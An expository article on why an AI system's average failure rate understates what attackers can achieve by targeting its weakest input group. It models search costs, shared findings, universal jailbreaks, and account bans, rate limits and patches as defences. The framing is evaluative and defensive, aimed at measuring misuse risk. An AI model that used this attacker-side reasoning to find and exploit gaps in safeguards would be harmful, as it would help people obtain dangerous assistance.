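# Average and worst-group failure rates when attackers choose the inputs to an AI system

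## Average failure rates, groups of inputs and who chooses the inputs

The average failure rate of an AI system is the share of its answers or actions that go wrong across everything its ordinary users send. The worst-group failure rate is the same share for the one kind of input on which the system goes wrong most often. The two rates can differ by a factor of hundreds for the same system. The average is a good guide to accidents if future inputs resemble past ones. It can be a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve, because an attacker can send different inputs from those ordinary users send.

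A failure here means an output or action that the developer meant the system not to produce. If a chat assistant gives a parent the wrong dose of a medicine, the failure is accidental harm, because the user did not seek it. If the assistant gives a burglar useful help, the failure is misuse, the deliberate use of a system to cause harm. A group is a set of inputs that share a feature, such as a language or a topic; statisticians call it a stratum or a subpopulation. Benign traffic means inputs from users who are not trying to cause a failure.

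### Two rates from one system

Suppose that every input belongs to exactly one group. Write w_g for the share of benign traffic that falls in group g, and p_g for the failure rate in that group. Then

average failure rate = sum over all groups of w_g × p_g

worst-group failure rate = the largest p_g

An invented system with three groups will serve as the example from here on.

| Group | Share of benign traffic (w_g) | Failure rate (p_g) | Requests, per million in all | Failures |
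| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 900,000 | 9 |
| B | 9.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 99,000 | 9.9 |
| C | 0.1% | 1 in 20 | 1,000 | 50 |
| All | 100% | 0.0000689 | 1,000,000 | 68.9 |

The average failure rate is 0.0000689, or about one failure in 14,500 requests. Group C's rate is 0.05, about 726 times the average. C accounts for about 73% of all failures but only 0.1% of requests. These shares determine the ratio of 726, because a group's failure rate divided by the average always equals its share of failures divided by its share of requests, here 72.6% over 0.1%. No group can account for more than 100% of failures, so the ratio for a group with share w_g of requests cannot exceed 1/w_g. This limit is 1,000 for C and higher for rarer groups.

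In this example, a developer who looked into the failures would soon notice group C, since most of them come from there. A group with very little traffic could go unnoticed. If a fourth group made up one millionth of the traffic and the system failed on half of its inputs, the average would rise by less than 1%, but the worst-group rate would rise from 0.05 to 0.5.

The worst-group rate therefore depends on how finely someone divides the traffic, which is awkward for a safety figure. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) addresses this by setting a minimum share α and finding the highest average loss over any subpopulation that makes up at least α of the data. If only the group labels A, B and C distinguish the inputs, that loss in the example is 0.0006 at α = 10%, 0.005 at α = 1% and 0.05 at α = 0.1%. At α = 100% it is the ordinary average.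 The paper also reverses the calculation, finding the smallest subpopulation size at which the system still meets a chosen limit on average loss. For a limit of one failure in 1,000, that size is about 5.5% of traffic. The limit is guaranteed only for subpopulations at least that large, and C is far smaller.

Even the failure rate for a single group is an average. A rate of 5% could mean that every input in C fails 5% of the time, or that 5% of the inputs always fail and the rest never do. Distinguishing these cases requires the request-level failure probability, which is the chance that one fixed input produces a failure when the system answers it once.

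### When nobody has labelled the groups

All of this assumes that the developer knows what the groups are. The standard example of not knowing them comes from medical imaging models that are now several generations old. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gave the name "hidden stratification" to the presence of unrecognised subsets in a dataset that may affect a model's performance and patients' outcomes.

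Their most worrying case was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients had labels for the condition but not for whether the patient already had a chest drain, the tube doctors commonly use to treat it. A radiologist reviewed an existing model's mistakes and noticed that many of the cases it had missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the test images for drains, and the team measured the model's performance again on each subset.

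They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.87 over all pneumothorax cases. It scored 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one, because it had partly learned to detect the drain. Since 80% of the cases in the test set had drains, the overall score mostly reflected the easier group. The cases without drains matter more medically, because a patient with a drain is already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

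The same authors' figures for hip fractures, unlike AUC, convert directly into failure rates. The model found 98.1% of the fractures in a test set of 643 and 90.0% of those a radiologist had classed as subtle. It missed 1.9% of all fractures and 10% of subtle ones, about five times the overall rate. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the cases and, on these figures, a little under a third of the misses. The 10% is based on only 38 subtle fractures, of which the model missed about four, though the reported difference was statistically significant.

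In the peer-reviewed version, under the same title, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) tested some of the reasons a group can do so badly without anyone noticing. They used CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs that sorts 100 narrow categories into 20 broad ones, and trained a model on the broad labels only. In the worst cases, its accuracy on a narrow category was more than 30 percentage points below its accuracy on the broad category containing it. When they removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data, accuracy on dolphins fell by 14 points. Accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell by only 4, so anyone tracking just the broad category would have seen a small drop. Besides rarity, they list poor labels, features that are hard to see, and misleading cues such as the drain as causes.

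They compared three ways of looking for hidden groups, none of which is guaranteed to find them all. Experts can list and label the groups in advance, but this protects only against the groups they thought of. A reviewer can look for patterns in the errors, which is how the drains were found, but may overlook a rare group. A clustering algorithm can sort the cases by the model's internal features. This worked rather well on the chest X-rays, where 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, it barely separated the groups.

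Large gaps between groups are not inevitable. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial system on 2,557 chest X-ray studies. The system scored 0.981 for simple pneumothorax, and the team found no clinically significant drop in any subgroup they examined, including those defined by the presence of a drain. This is good evidence that broad training can close a known gap, but it cannot rule out gaps in subgroups that nobody examined. Developers usually divide their test data by recorded attributes, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses weaknesses tied to properties of the image signal that clinics don't record. Similarly, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), training methods that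 aim at the worst group typically assume that the groups are already known, at least roughly.

### A rate for a system and its inputs

The same chest X-ray model scored 0.94 on one set of images and 0.77 on another. Similarly, if group C in the three-group example grows from 0.1% to 1% of traffic, with A and B shrinking in proportion, the average failure rate rises to about 0.00052, seven and a half times what it was, even though the system hasn't changed.

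Reliability engineers have long held that a reliability figure applies to a system together with the environment in which people use it, so whoever quotes the figure ought to name both. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) wrote in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* that, strictly speaking, there is no such thing as "the" reliability of a system.

Software engineers have a standard way to describe a program's environment, called the operational profile. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define it as a specification of the program's inputs and their relative frequencies. In their test procedure, the tester picks test cases in proportion to those frequencies, records the running time between failures, and continues until they can conclude from a statistical model, with the desired confidence, that the failure rate is below the target.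 In their worked example, after 98 failures in 11 hours of processor time, the tester could be 95% sure that the program would fail no more than about 1.5 times an hour. They recommend the same method for customers buying software, with test runs selected at random from a profile that the customer and supplier have agreed on. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, extended the idea from testing to development, where the profile is used to help decide how much effort each function gets.

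This is a sensible way to allocate a limited number of tests if the aim is to predict what ordinary users will experience, but rare groups get very little testing. Of 10,000 test requests drawn from the example's benign traffic, only about ten will come from C. The expected number of failures in the whole test is 0.69, and the chance of seeing none is about one half. If all 10,000 requests come from C instead, about 500 will fail. Musa and Ackerman treat finding the inputs on which a program fails as a separate job of system testing, outside reliability measurement.

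### Safety and security

An operational profile describes people who choose inputs for their own purposes, such as getting a recipe or a bug fix, and who encounter failures only by chance. The traditional engineering distinction between safety and security depends on whether this assumption holds. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and AI security as resilience against intentional attack. It illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the recipient detect random corruption but not tampering by an intelligent adversary, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect tampering, the sender and recipient need a code that depends on a secret key.

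Usage is not settled. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as a safety problem, as do many people in the field. The choice of word matters less than whether someone chose the inputs to find a failure.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that, given enough data, probabilities describe accidents quite well, though rare surprises remain. Past frequencies are a worse guide to attackers, who change their methods and go for the weakest point. In their thought experiment, users stumble into a route to failure once in a million times, but an attacker who controls it can exploit it every time. "Every time" is the extreme case. In the three-group example, an attacker who sends only C inputs still fails 19 times out of 20 on a single try. But the thought experiment explains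 why safety and security work optimise different things. In safety work the developer typically minimises an expected loss over a fixed distribution, which in the notation above is the sum of w_g × p_g. In security work the developer minimises the largest loss that an adversary can cause, which is the largest p_g if the adversary can do no more than pick a group.

The weakness can be the same in both cases. Littlewood and colleagues distinguish how a fault got into a system from how someone triggers it. An attacker can use the weakness in group C even if nobody planted it, and Littlewood and colleagues count any deliberate attempt to exploit a fault as a security matter, even if the fault is accidental. They also doubt that security can have a fixed operational profile. Attackers learn, drop approaches that have stopped working and invent new ones, so the distribution of inputs changes in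 response to the system. They contrast attackers with "merely randomly perverse nature". For deliberate attacks, they propose measuring the effort an attacker must make before the first breach instead of the running time before the first failure.

They then partly withdraw the contrast. The two situations may look much alike to the owner, since in both he sees inputs he had not thought of, and they conclude that probability can still be the right tool for security if applied with care over the details. That seems right to methodologists in either field only if the probabilities are conditional on who is sending the inputs, because an owner can learn little about an attacker's next move from frequencies in benign traffic.

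Qi and colleagues point out that a safeguard may still prevent a good deal of accidental harm even if attackers can get around it, though some people conclude from such attacks that it is worthless. A fair test evaluates the safeguard once against ordinary users and once against adversaries. It is also a mistake to treat a low failure rate among ordinary users as evidence that a system will withstand an attack.

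Real services have both kinds of user, along with some who are hard to classify, such as the people Qi and colleagues mention who give a system provocative inputs out of curiosity or for fun. The developer of the three-group system can truthfully publish a failure rate of either 0.0000689 or 0.05. Which should it report when some users are trying to make the system fail?

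## How choosing inputs turns the average into the worst-group rate

The answer depends on how those users spread their requests over the groups. Write q_g for the share of one user's requests that falls in group g, and suppose for now that the user's inputs within each group are typical of that group. Then

failure rate for this user = sum over all groups of q_g × p_g

If the user's requests have the same mix of groups as benign traffic, q_g equals w_g and the formula gives the average failure rate (0.0000689 in the three-group example), but attackers have no reason to keep to that mix.

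Let M be the largest p_g, which is the worst-group failure rate. For any mix of requests, the sum of q_g × p_g is at most the sum of q_g × M, which equals M because the shares q_g add up to 1. An attacker who sends every request to the worst group gets exactly M, so M is the highest failure rate an attacker can reach by choosing among groups. In the example, M is 0.05.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, get the same result from linear programming. They let future inputs be any mixture of the groups. The expected loss is linear in the mixing weights, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible weights, where a single group has all the weight.

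Linearity also means that an attacker who targets C with only some of their requests gets a proportional share of the gain. Someone who sends 10% of their requests to C and otherwise behaves like an ordinary user has a failure rate of about 0.005, which is 73 times the average.

If an attacker can make 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − r)^100, where r is the failure rate per try. This comes to 0.7% at the average rate and 99.4% at group C's rate.

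The 99.4% figure assumes independent attempts, with the attacker drawing a new input from C each time. If the system always fails on 5% of C's inputs and never on the rest, an attacker who picks one input from C at random and sends it 100 times has only a 5% chance of success. But if each request has a 5% chance of causing a failure, whichever input in C is used, repeating one input works as well as switching.

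### Failures that are worth more to an attacker

An attacker may value some failures more than others, though so far we have counted them all equally. For example, an attacker who wants help with a burglary gains nothing from making an assistant swear. Let v_g be the value the attacker places on a success in group g. The expected value of a try is the sum of q_g × p_g × v_g over all groups. This sum is also linear in the shares q_g, so the attacker does best by drawing every input from the group with the largest p_g × v_g.

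In the example, the attacker prefers B to C if a success in B is worth more than 500 times as much as one in C, and prefers A to C if a success in A is worth more than 5,000 times as much. These factors are large but not absurd if failures in C are merely embarrassing and failures in B are dangerous. An attacker may therefore target a group on which the system fails only once in 10,000 requests.

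Game theorists have a similar formula for physical security. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) analyses games in which a defender with limited resources covers some targets and an attacker chooses which to attack. Software based on such models planned checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and assigned air marshals to flights. The attacker's expected payoff is a sum over targets, weighted by the probability of attacking each one. If we replace targets with groups and uncovered targets with system failures, this is the sum above plus a term for the payoff from unsuccessful attacks. That payoff could be negative if, for example, the attacker loses an account.

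The attacker's values need not match the defender's losses. Korzhyk and colleagues cite earlier work on terrorism in which the attacker also cares about the cost of mounting the attack and the target's propaganda value, neither of which need matter much to the defender. In one of their examples, three targets appeal equally to the attacker, but the defender gains different amounts from catching the attacker at each. With one resource, the defender minimises the attacker's best payoff by covering each target with probability 1/3, but maximises their own worst-case payoff by covering the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11.

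A developer can avoid guessing at attackers' motives by using its own losses instead. If h_g is the harm from a failure in group g, an attacker who only chooses among groups can't cause more expected harm per try than the largest p_g × h_g. The proof is the same as before. The actual expected harm may be much lower, because attackers may not be trying to maximize it or may choose badly. Korzhyk and colleagues concede that their model assumes attackers respond optimally, which may not hold in practice.

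### Limiting how far the mix can shift

Putting every request in one group is an extreme case. A change in an ordinary user base, such as a launch in a new country, also moves q away from w, but usually by less. The worst-subpopulation measure from Li and colleagues covers the range in between through its minimum share α.

In their formal definition, a distribution Q is a subpopulation of the data distribution P if P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ for some a of at least α and some distribution Q′. The measure is the highest expected loss over all such Q. This is equivalent to letting a user multiply any group's share by at most 1/α. The worst subpopulation is filled with inputs from the worst group first, then from the next worst, until their total share of the data reaches α.

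| α | Largest factor by which a group's share can grow | Worst subpopulation | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | All benign traffic | 0.0000689 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1% C, 99% B | 0.000599 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10% C, 90% B | 0.00509 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | All C | 0.05 |

A developer who expects its user base to drift might reasonably choose an α of 0.1. But any α above 0.001 gives too low a failure rate for an attacker who can choose to send only C.

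The table uses known values of p_g. In a real test, the developer sees whether each request failed, but not how likely requests of that kind were to fail. Li and colleagues handle this in two stages. The tester first chooses the attributes that define subpopulations, such as region, language or length of input, and fits a model on part of the data to predict the loss from those attributes. On the rest of the data, the tester ranks cases by predicted loss and averages the predictions for the worst share α. Because the predictions will be somewhat wrong, the tester corrects this average by adding the average gap between actual and predicted loss among those worst cases. The tester then repeats the procedure with the parts of the data in different roles and averages the results.

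Under some regularity conditions, the error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, even if the first-stage predictions improve more slowly. In large samples, the tester can also put an ordinary confidence interval around the estimate. For finite samples, the paper proves error bounds that contain a factor of 1/α. Other things being equal, the bound is therefore 100 times wider at α = 0.001 than at α = 0.1, but small values of α matter most against attackers.

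Li and colleagues tested the method on predictions of the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. They suggest setting α to match the size of the smallest group one wants to protect. Here that was the least represented racial group among patients aged 50 or over, about 5% of the data. At that α, the prediction loss was up to six times the average loss. Simple linear regression did about as well as the more complicated models, both on average and on small subpopulations.

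A second test used satellite photographs and image models that are now old. Of four models with roughly 60% accuracy on photographs from 2002 to 2013, one had the lowest average loss and another had the best worst-case figures for small subpopulations. On photographs from 2016 to 2018, the model with the best worst-case figures was 56% accurate, against 51% for the model with the lowest average loss. On the photographs from Africa, the figures were 38% and 31%. This is only one comparison, and nobody chose the photographs to cause errors, but it suggests that the worst-case figure gives information about future performance that the average does not.

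### Training for the worst group

Machine-learning researchers have also tried to reduce the worst-group rate directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a model to minimise the largest average loss of any group instead of the average loss over all the data. The group DRO results of Sagawa and colleagues come from an earlier generation of models, but they show how far apart the average and worst-group rates can be.

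In one task, Sagawa and colleagues trained a model to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, with groups defined by hair colour and gender. Ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group. Group DRO with standard settings did no better, because the model had learned its training examples almost perfectly and had practically no loss left to reduce in any group. When the researchers stopped training early, group DRO reached 91.8% on average and 88.3% in the worst group.

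The worst-group failure rate fell from 58.9% to 11.7%, while the average failure rate rose from 5.2% to 8.2%. A customer who chose between the two models by average accuracy would have picked the one that is far easier to exploit.

### The attacker may draw the groups differently

Attackers can group inputs differently than the evaluator did. Suppose that half of C's inputs fail 10% of the time and the other half never fail. The evaluator measures a 5% failure rate for C. An attacker who can tell the halves apart can use only the inputs that sometimes fail, which raises the rate to 10% and reduces the average number of tries needed for a first success from twenty to ten.

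But an attacker who can't tell B from C, and sends a typical mixture of both, gets a failure rate of only 0.000599. So the relevant groups are the ones attackers can distinguish and target, and the evaluator has to guess which groups those are.

Recorded attributes, though a natural first guess, are not very reliable for finding the groups on which a model fails. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that performed better on one sex than the other. Rebalancing the data by sex didn't help. Like the pneumothorax model, this one had learned to rely on chest drains. It also relied on heart monitor wires, and both were present in different proportions among men and women. Once researchers balanced the test images for drains and wires, the model did equally well on both sexes. An evaluator with only sex labels would have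 found the gap but missed the features that caused it.

Alloula and colleagues then imitated this situation in four datasets of images and text. They trained 306 models, using four group-based methods (including group DRO) and up to 15 ways of drawing the groups. Some groupings led to much better results than ordinary training, while others led to worse ones. They conclude that a gap between groups is not enough reason to use those groups for training. They studied fairness and accuracy, not attacks, but the same caution applies to a safety evaluation that reports the worst result among whichever groups were easy to label.

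A group can also contain different kinds of request. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of language models, warns that raw refusal rates can misrepresent how well a model protects each demographic group, because some groups appear more often in the toxic part of a benchmark and others in the benign part. A high refusal rate for one group might only mean that more of its test prompts were toxic. To compare groups fairly, an evaluator needs to separate toxic and benign prompts.

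### When the worst case says nothing

The obvious remedy is to use finer groups. Splitting a group can never lower the worst-group rate, because the group's rate is a weighted average of its parts' rates, so at least one part must have a rate at least as high. But if the evaluator keeps splitting until each input is its own group, the worst-group rate becomes the highest request-level failure probability of any input. For a system that always gives the same answer to the same input, that is 1 if any input fails. Such a system with one bad input in a billion gets the same score as one that fails half the time.

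*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) describes a medical benchmark question that all 34 tested models answered incorrectly, 33 of them with an error that the paper classes as high-risk. If that question is treated as a group, every model has a worst-group rate of 100% for wrong answers, so the figure doesn't help anyone choose between them. The question is still useful to developers as a case to fix.

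A minimum size for subpopulations doesn't solve the problem if the evaluator can assemble them from individual inputs. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that, for a system whose answers don't vary and whose every answer is either right or wrong,

failure rate of the worst share α = the smaller of 1 and (average failure rate ÷ α)

The worst share α of the data includes failing inputs before any others. If failing inputs make up less than α of the data, the share contains all of them and successes fill the rest, so its failure rate is the average divided by α. Otherwise it contains only failures and its rate is 1. With an average of 0.0000689 and α = 0.001, the rate is 0.0689. This is just the average rescaled, so it doesn't depend on how the failures are distributed over topics or languages.

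Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) had already shown this for a wider class of worst cases in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*. When an imagined adversary can change the weight of each data point separately, within an overall limit, the adversarial error rate ranks models in the same order as the ordinary error rate, except that all models with an adversarial error rate of 1 tie.

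The objection still applies when failures are weighted by severity. According to *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), if at least a share 1 − α of cases have zero loss, the average loss over the worst share α is again the overall average divided by α, however large the individual losses are. Most requests to a well-made system cause no harm, so this condition will usually hold unless α is very small.

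Many AI systems vary their answers, and the formula doesn't hold for them. Zhai and colleagues give the example of five models that are each right 90% of the time, where at least four of the five are right on every input. Used alone, each model fails on 100% of its worst tenth of inputs. A system that picks one of the five at random for each answer still fails 10% of the time on average, but no more than 20% of the time on any input. This protects a user who asks once, but an attacker who can repeat a request ten times, with a new random pick each time, has up to an 89% chance of at least one failure.

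### What makes a worst case informative

Hu and colleagues' own remedy is to restrict the adversary. Someone who knows the application divides the data into groups in advance, and the adversary can change the share of each group but not the mix of inputs within it. The selection formula began with the same assumption, under which the worst case can rank models differently from the average.

In experiments on a standard dataset called Adult, a model with ordinary training was wrong on 15.3% of cases, and on 30.4% after the worst allowed shift in group shares. A model trained for such shifts was wrong on 18.7% of cases before the shift and 19.1% after it. Training against an adversary who could reweight individual data points gave error rates of 15.4% and 30.4%, almost the same as ordinary training.

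Hu and colleagues also show that, for moderate shifts and one common measure of their size, the worst case equals the average rate plus the standard deviation of the group rates, weighted by w_g, times the square root of the permitted shift. In the three-group example, the standard deviation is 0.00158, about 23 times the average. If every group had the same failure rate, the standard deviation would be zero, and an attacker would gain nothing by choosing among the groups.

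For attackers, the restriction has to come from what they can do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticised much of the research at the time for studying abstract games unconnected to a specific security problem. They argue that a useful model of an attacker should include "meaningful restrictions on their capabilities" but still let the attacker do damage. It should specify whether the attacker needs a particular failure or just any failure, what they know about the system, and which inputs they can send.

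Their narrowest category of input allows only changes to an existing item that no human could notice, and their broadest allows any input at all. Many real cases fall between these. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can alter the video to avoid automatic detection, but viewers must still be able to watch the fight. Similarly, someone who wants a system's help with a crime is limited to requests whose answers would help. Inputs that only produce failures useless to that attacker don't belong in the attacker's worst group, however often the system fails on them.

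An evaluator who wants an informative worst-group rate should therefore define the groups before looking at which inputs failed, using features that an attacker could deliberately target. Each group needs enough test inputs for a reliable estimate, and the failures should be ones that serve the attacker's purpose. Even then, the rate is not a strict upper bound. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that inputs within a group stay typical, since attackers can design their inputs around a particular model, as Gilmer and colleagues point out. An attacker who does this within C may succeed more than 5% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know about C will succeed less often, at least until they find it.

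## What it costs an attacker to find the weak group

An attacker who doesn't know about group C has to look for it. Suppose the attacker can think of 200 groups and has no reason to prefer any of them. Suppose also that the system fails on 5% of tries in C and almost never in the other 199. If the attacker picks a group at random for each try, the chance of success is about 1/200 × 1/20, or 1 in 4,000, so the first success takes about 4,000 tries on average. After that the attacker knows which group to use, and each further success takes about 20 tries.

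Searching systematically hardly helps. An attacker who tries every group once, then every group again, and so on, needs about 3,900 tries on average. No other order does better if the attacker learns only whether each try worked, because 19 out of 20 tries fail even in C, so one failure is weak evidence that a group is not C. A good hunch helps far more, since an attacker who can narrow the list to ten groups needs only about 200 tries.

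The number of tries needed varies widely around these averages. An attacker who makes 4,000 random tries still has a 37% chance of no success, but one attacker in ten will succeed within about 420 tries. If a hundred people search independently at the same pace, the first success will come after each has made about 40 tries, on average.

### Spreading the cost of a finding

What matters next is how many successes come out of one finding.

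| Successes from one finding | Total tries | Tries per success | Effective failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.025% |
| 10 | 4,180 | 418 | 0.24% |
| 100 | 5,980 | 60 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 23,980 | 24 | 4.2% |

The table is the same whether one attacker has all the successes or a hundred people read about C online and have one each. If the finder sells the information instead, a buyer who wants one success saves 3,980 tries on average and should be willing to pay up to what those tries would cost.

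An attacker's failed attempts can be worth money. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of an attacker guessing passwords from a finite list. Each wrong guess shortens the list, and she could sell the remaining list to another attacker. Similarly, in the search for C, 60 failed tries in one group reduce the odds that it is the weak one to about a twentieth of what they were.

If C's 5% rate comes from a few inputs that always fail, an attacker who finds one can share it, and each further success takes one try instead of 20. A universal jailbreak is even more useful to an attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses this term for an automatic or trivially easy procedure that turns any question into an input that gets the answer an unrestricted model would give.

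Security economists met the same problem in software that many organisations install. In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, Schechter and Smith (2003) start from the "cost to break", the cost of finding and exploiting a weakness in a system. They point out that an organisation isn't safe just because this cost exceeds what a thief could steal from it, since the thief can also steal from every other organisation with the same software. A developer whose one model answers millions of people is in much the same position.

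### Losing access

So far a failed try has cost the attacker nothing except the try. Suppose instead that each failed try ends the attacker's access with probability d, and write S for the chance of a success before that happens. The next try succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it fails but the attacker keeps their access, and their chance is S again. Therefore

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) × S

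and solving for S gives

chance of success before exclusion = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

When d is 2%, an attacker who knows about C has a 72% chance of succeeding before losing access. The chance is 1.2% for an attacker who is still searching the 200 groups and 0.34% for one who succeeds at the average rate. Raising d to 10% lowers the informed attacker's chance to 34% and the searcher's to 0.25%. Even if every failed try ended access, the informed attacker would succeed 5% of the time.

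Exclusion is more effective against attacks that need several successes. *Intrusion process modeling for security quantification* treats an intrusion as a series of phases, and the system can detect the attacker and stop the whole attempt in any of them. If an attack on the example system needed three successes in a row before exclusion, its chance of succeeding at d = 2% would be 38% in C and about 1 in 25 million at the average rate.

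### New accounts, rate limits and patches

An excluded attacker may open another account. The average number of exclusions per success is d(1 − p)/p. At d = 2%, that is 80 during the search for C and 0.38 for each success afterwards. If opening an account takes a minute, 80 exclusions are a nuisance. If each account needs a verified identity, they may be enough to stop the search, but this will hardly affect the attacker who bought the finding and doesn't need to search.

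Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this cost separately. Their hypothetical developer tells the people it pays to test its safeguards when it would have banned them, and adds time to their score. It doesn't actually ban them, because they would then spend less time looking for weaknesses. A second team tries to get around the identity checks, and its results help decide how much time to add.

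A rate limit spreads the same number of tries over more days. At 100 tries a day, the search takes 40 days on average, and after that the attacker succeeds about five times a day. With ten accounts, the search takes four days on average. A rate limit alone mostly delays the attacker, which helps if the developer makes use of the extra time.

Suppose the developer notices the first success and fixes C 24 hours later. The attacker gets about five more successes in that day, for a total of six from 4,100 tries, an effective failure rate of 0.15%. But if a hundred attackers hear about C as soon as it is found, together they can get about 500 successes before the fix. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe updates its models every 24 hours to address newly found weaknesses. It also pays people who report weaknesses, and buys them on black markets if the price falls below what a novice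 attacker might conceivably spend.

Schechter and Smith give a formula for what patching does to a thief who uses one weakness on target after target:

value of the weakness = (expected takings per theft − expected punishment per theft) ÷ P_d

Here P_d is the chance that one use of the weakness exposes it and leads to a patch. Doubling P_d halves the value of the weakness, even if the defenders don't catch more thieves or stop more first attacks. The formula assumes unlimited, equally attractive targets. In the example, if each success has a 1% chance of leading to a fix, finding the weakness once yields 100 successes on average, at 60 tries each. If the chance is 10%, it yields ten successes on average, at 418 tries each.

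A thief can respond by attacking many targets at once, before anyone can patch them. Schechter and Smith assume that such a thief risks losing everything if any one of the thefts goes wrong. If every target holds the same amount and each adds one percentage point to that risk, the thief does best with 50 targets. That gives an even chance of keeping everything, for an expected gain of 25 targets' worth. Attacking quickly therefore has a downside too, but only if defenders can recover what the thief took, and nobody can recover dangerous information from an attacker who has read it.

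After a patch, attackers need to find another weak group, and there may be many. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* recounts an earlier argument that defenders must work much harder than a dedicated attacker, because finding one bug is easier than finding them all. If ten of the 200 groups are as weak as C, an attacker trying at random needs about 400 tries for a first success, while a tester using the same method needs about 11,700 to see a failure in all ten.

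### Effort in place of operating time

The number of tries is a crude measure of the effort an attack takes, because it leaves out the attacker's skill, the hours spent reading, and any tools that somebody else wrote. Littlewood and colleagues proposed a broader measure of effort, which can include money, elapsed time, experience, ability, and practice on a different system. It can also account for a bribe, which takes no time but is more likely to work if it is larger. They argued against using the system's running time because a system full of weaknesses can run indefinitely without a breach if nobody attacks it.

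Let E be the effort needed for the next breach, which is a random quantity. Littlewood and colleagues define the security function as

R(e) = P(E > e)

R(e) is the chance that the system survives an attack of effort e. It corresponds to the reliability function, the chance that a program runs for a given time without failing. If f(e) is the probability density of E, the hazard rate f(e)/R(e) is the rate at which breaches occur at effort e, given no earlier breach. For random search among the 200 groups, with effort counted in tries, the hazard rate is constant at 1/4,000 and R(e) is very nearly exp(−e/4,000). Reliability engineers use the same exponential curve for programs that fail at random.

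Littlewood and colleagues doubted that attackers have a fixed operational profile, and also that real attacks would follow this curve. Attackers presumably try their best ideas first, which should lower the hazard rate as those ideas run out, but they also learn from their failures, which should raise it. The two effects might roughly cancel, but we would need data to know. R(e) might also level off above zero, since some systems may be impossible to breach however much effort an attacker makes.

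Combining attackers is harder still. If they act independently and succeed at random, only their total effort matters, so forty attackers with 100 tries each are as dangerous as one with 4,000. Littlewood and colleagues call this assumption very naive, because attackers may learn from each other or draw on the same small stock of ideas. If all forty try the same ten groups and C isn't one of them, their 4,000 tries achieve nothing. They also note that many breaches may follow the first with little effort, as in the search example, so a model of the first breach is only a starting point.

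R(e) is also conditional on effort. An owner who wants to know the chance of a breach this year needs to know how much effort attackers will make, and Littlewood and colleagues concede that this is hard to find out.

### Thirteen students and a computer network

Some of the same researchers then tried to measure effort. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) asked final-year computer engineering students in Gothenburg to attack a network of 22 workstations that other people were using as normal. Thirteen took part over seven weeks and sent in 37 reports of attacks and 25 of breaches, almost half of them in the first few days.

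Olovsson and colleagues had no principled way to combine the students' effort into one number. Some students reported their thinking time, while others counted only time at the keyboard. Students also ran software on many machines in parallel, used programs other people had written, and set up attacks that lay dormant until another user did something. The reward for a breach was at least as hard to quantify.

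The pilot failed as a measurement, but it is informative about search. About two thirds of the methods were standard ones that the students mostly knew beforehand, so other people had already done the work of finding them. Very few students tried anything more after one or two breaches, and some were disappointed that it had been so easy. The system's administrator took only one action that was definitely a response to the attackers, though the attackers may also have caused a few shutdowns for excessive load. In the notation above, d was close to zero.

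A follow-up paper, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997), proposed that attackers go through three phases. They learn about the system, then use standard attacks, then try to invent new ones. Success should be much more likely in the standard phase than in the other two. In the experiments, the times between breaches in the standard phase followed an exponential distribution, which suggests that ordinary reliability methods could work there. This supports the analogy for attackers who use known weaknesses, but it doesn't help much in estimating the effort needed to find new ones.

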